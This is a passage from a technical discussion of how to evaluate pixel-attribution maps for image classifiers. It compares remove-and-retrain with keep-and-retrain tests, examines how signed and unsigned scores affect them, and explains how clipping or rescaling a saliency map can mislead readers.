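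Integrated gradients performed best on small images but barely better than random on Swin-T. When only the top 10% of pixels remained, accuracy was 9.9%, against 8.0% for random pixels and 42.9% for the smoothed version. Cai and colleagues found that the method often gave high scores to uninformative regions. They suggest this happens because the path has a long flat stretch and because interactions cancel along it. Smoothing helps with the second problem because the noise makes the method average over different paths.

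This result counts in favour of the new tests, since it shows that a method can do badly on them even when their designers expected it to do well. It also shows that the small-image results do not justify recommending integrated gradients in general.

None of these experiments used occlusion, which would probably require too much computation. With 196 patches per image, occlusion maps for ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs would take about 252 million runs of the model before any retraining. The mechanism should still apply to occlusion maps, because it depends only on the order of removal, but these experiments did not measure how large the effect would be.

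The experiments also do not separate sign flips from other negative scores. A surviving feature might have raised the target's logit, lowered it, or received a negative score by mistake. Running ROAR twice with the same attribution method, once to explain the confidence and once to explain the target's logit, could help distinguish these cases. Features at the bottom of the first ranking that raise the target's logit would move to the upper part of the second. The difference in accuracy between the runs would roughly show how much sign flips matter, though the logit's arbitrary zero point could also affect the order.

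### The dispute over keeping features

Hooker and colleagues had already tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining. All the methods they tested scored within a fairly narrow range, so they rejected this test as "a far weaker discriminator" than removing them.

Cai and colleagues reply that this comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. Some of the methods, such as SmoothGrad-Squared, square the scores before averaging them, which discards the signs. For these methods, ROAR is the same as |ROAR|, so it avoids the Sign issue. Comparing them with signed methods overstates how well ROAR tells methods apart.

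Hooker and colleagues' results for Food 101, a set of food photographs, support this reply. Across all twelve methods, accuracy varied by 75 percentage points after removing the top 90% of pixels, but by only 16 points after keeping the top 10%. Among the six methods with signed scores, it varied by 14 points in the first test and 12 in the second. Most of ROAR's apparent advantage therefore comes from the gap between signed and unsigned methods.

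The sign issue cannot explain the whole gap. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods without averaging, those methods went from worse than random to only slightly better than random. Squaring many noisy estimates and then averaging them produced the large gains. They could not say why, but noticed that removing features according to the resulting maps tended to remove whole objects.

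*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) offers a possible reason, a bias in ROAR towards compact regions. On photographs of birds, removing a random 90% of pixels left accuracy at 62.0% after retraining, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it at 5.3%. Neither choice uses information about the model. Blurring or pooling an existing map cannot add such information either, yet it improved the map's ROAR result in 150 of 162 comparisons. Most of these maps already used squared scores, so ranking by magnitude does not remove the bias.

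Keeping features also has a weakness, which Cai and colleagues do not discuss. The mechanism behind Theorem 1 can work in reverse. If fur ranks high in jaguar photographs and low in leopard photographs, keeping the top-ranked pixels preserves the fur only in the jaguar photographs. In the example with 80% and 100% visibility, the fur's information about the jaguar class would rise from 0.324 bits to the full 0.918 bits, and a retrained network could identify every jaguar by its fur alone. Some of the high accuracy under KEAR may therefore come from the class-dependent choice of pixels rather than from the information in the original pixels.

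SmoothGrad's results on Food 101 show that high accuracy after keeping only the top-ranked pixels is not enough to show that the signs of the scores are informative. Keeping the top 10% of pixels gave 83.3% accuracy, close to the 84.5% for intact photographs, but keeping the bottom 10% gave 83.1%. By the check described above, the signs of these scores give almost no information about which pixels support the predicted class.

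### Choosing a test

For squared SmoothGrad on Food 101, keeping the top 10% of pixels gave 73.1%, and removing the top 90% gave 8.3%. It therefore does worse than ordinary SmoothGrad on the first test and much better on the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the corresponding tests without retraining can also rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They conclude that researchers must justify their choice of test by what the explanation claims and how people will use it.

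The earlier leopard example, in which either ear was enough for recognition, shows how this happens. A map that highlights one ear scores well if we keep that ear and remove the rest, but poorly if we remove that ear and keep the rest.

Ranking by magnitude is a good way to test whether a map includes everything relevant, as when an auditor wants to know whether a model could still access some information after the highlighted regions are removed. Keeping only the top-ranked features is a better way to test whether those features support the prediction, and it doesn't penalise a map for omitting duplicates that the model never used. Retraining only the last layer makes sense for a large pretrained network, or when the question is about one particular network rather than what any network could learn from the data.

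Retraining does not help explain how one model responds to one photograph, because the retrained model is not the one that made the prediction. Without retraining, the value used to replace removed features matters more, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that it can change which attribution method ranks best.

Reports of these tests also need to specify the ranking rule, because tests with the same name can use different rules. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top features are removed. Sarpong and Commey describe the top features as those whose scores have the largest magnitudes, whereas Shanklin and colleagues use those with the highest signed scores. If the test removed two of the four patches in the leopard photograph, these would be the face and the fur under the first rule, but the face and the grass under the second.

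### Clipped and absolute maps

Similar choices affect maps that people look at. Clipping negative values to zero, as standard Grad-CAM does, would give the fur the same value as the sky and rank it below the grass. A reader would conclude that the model ignored the fur. Clipping is reasonable for a map of what raised confidence, as long as the caption explains that blank areas may have lowered it.

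With absolute values, the fur still appears as the second most important patch, but in the same colour as the face. Readers can see that the model responds to the fur, but not that covering it makes the model more confident. The three negative patches discussed earlier would also look like support for leopard, although each was negative for a different reason.

Rescaling a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is even more misleading. The fur would get 0, the sky 0.37, the grass 0.40 and the face 1. The sky, which has no effect on the prediction, would appear moderately important.

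When software averages several scores for the same pixel, the result also depends on whether it takes absolute values before or after averaging. If one window gives a pixel +0.1 and an overlapping window gives it −0.1, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 0.1. Neither result shows that the scores had opposite signs, since two scores of 0 would also give 0 and two scores of +0.1 would also give 0.1.

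Some evaluations also ignore negative scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes faithfulness measures that consider only features with positive attributions. Such a measure would give the same result whether the fur scored −0.116 or −0.5. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods in synthetic settings with known answers, instead compares positive scores with the features that should be positive and negative scores with those that should be negative. It also makes a comparison that ignores signs. A method that finds the right features but gives them the wrong signs does well on this second comparison and badly on the first.

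In a published occlusion map, a two-colour scale with a neutral colour at zero shows both the sign and the size of each score. A map of absolute values printed beside it can show overall relevance.
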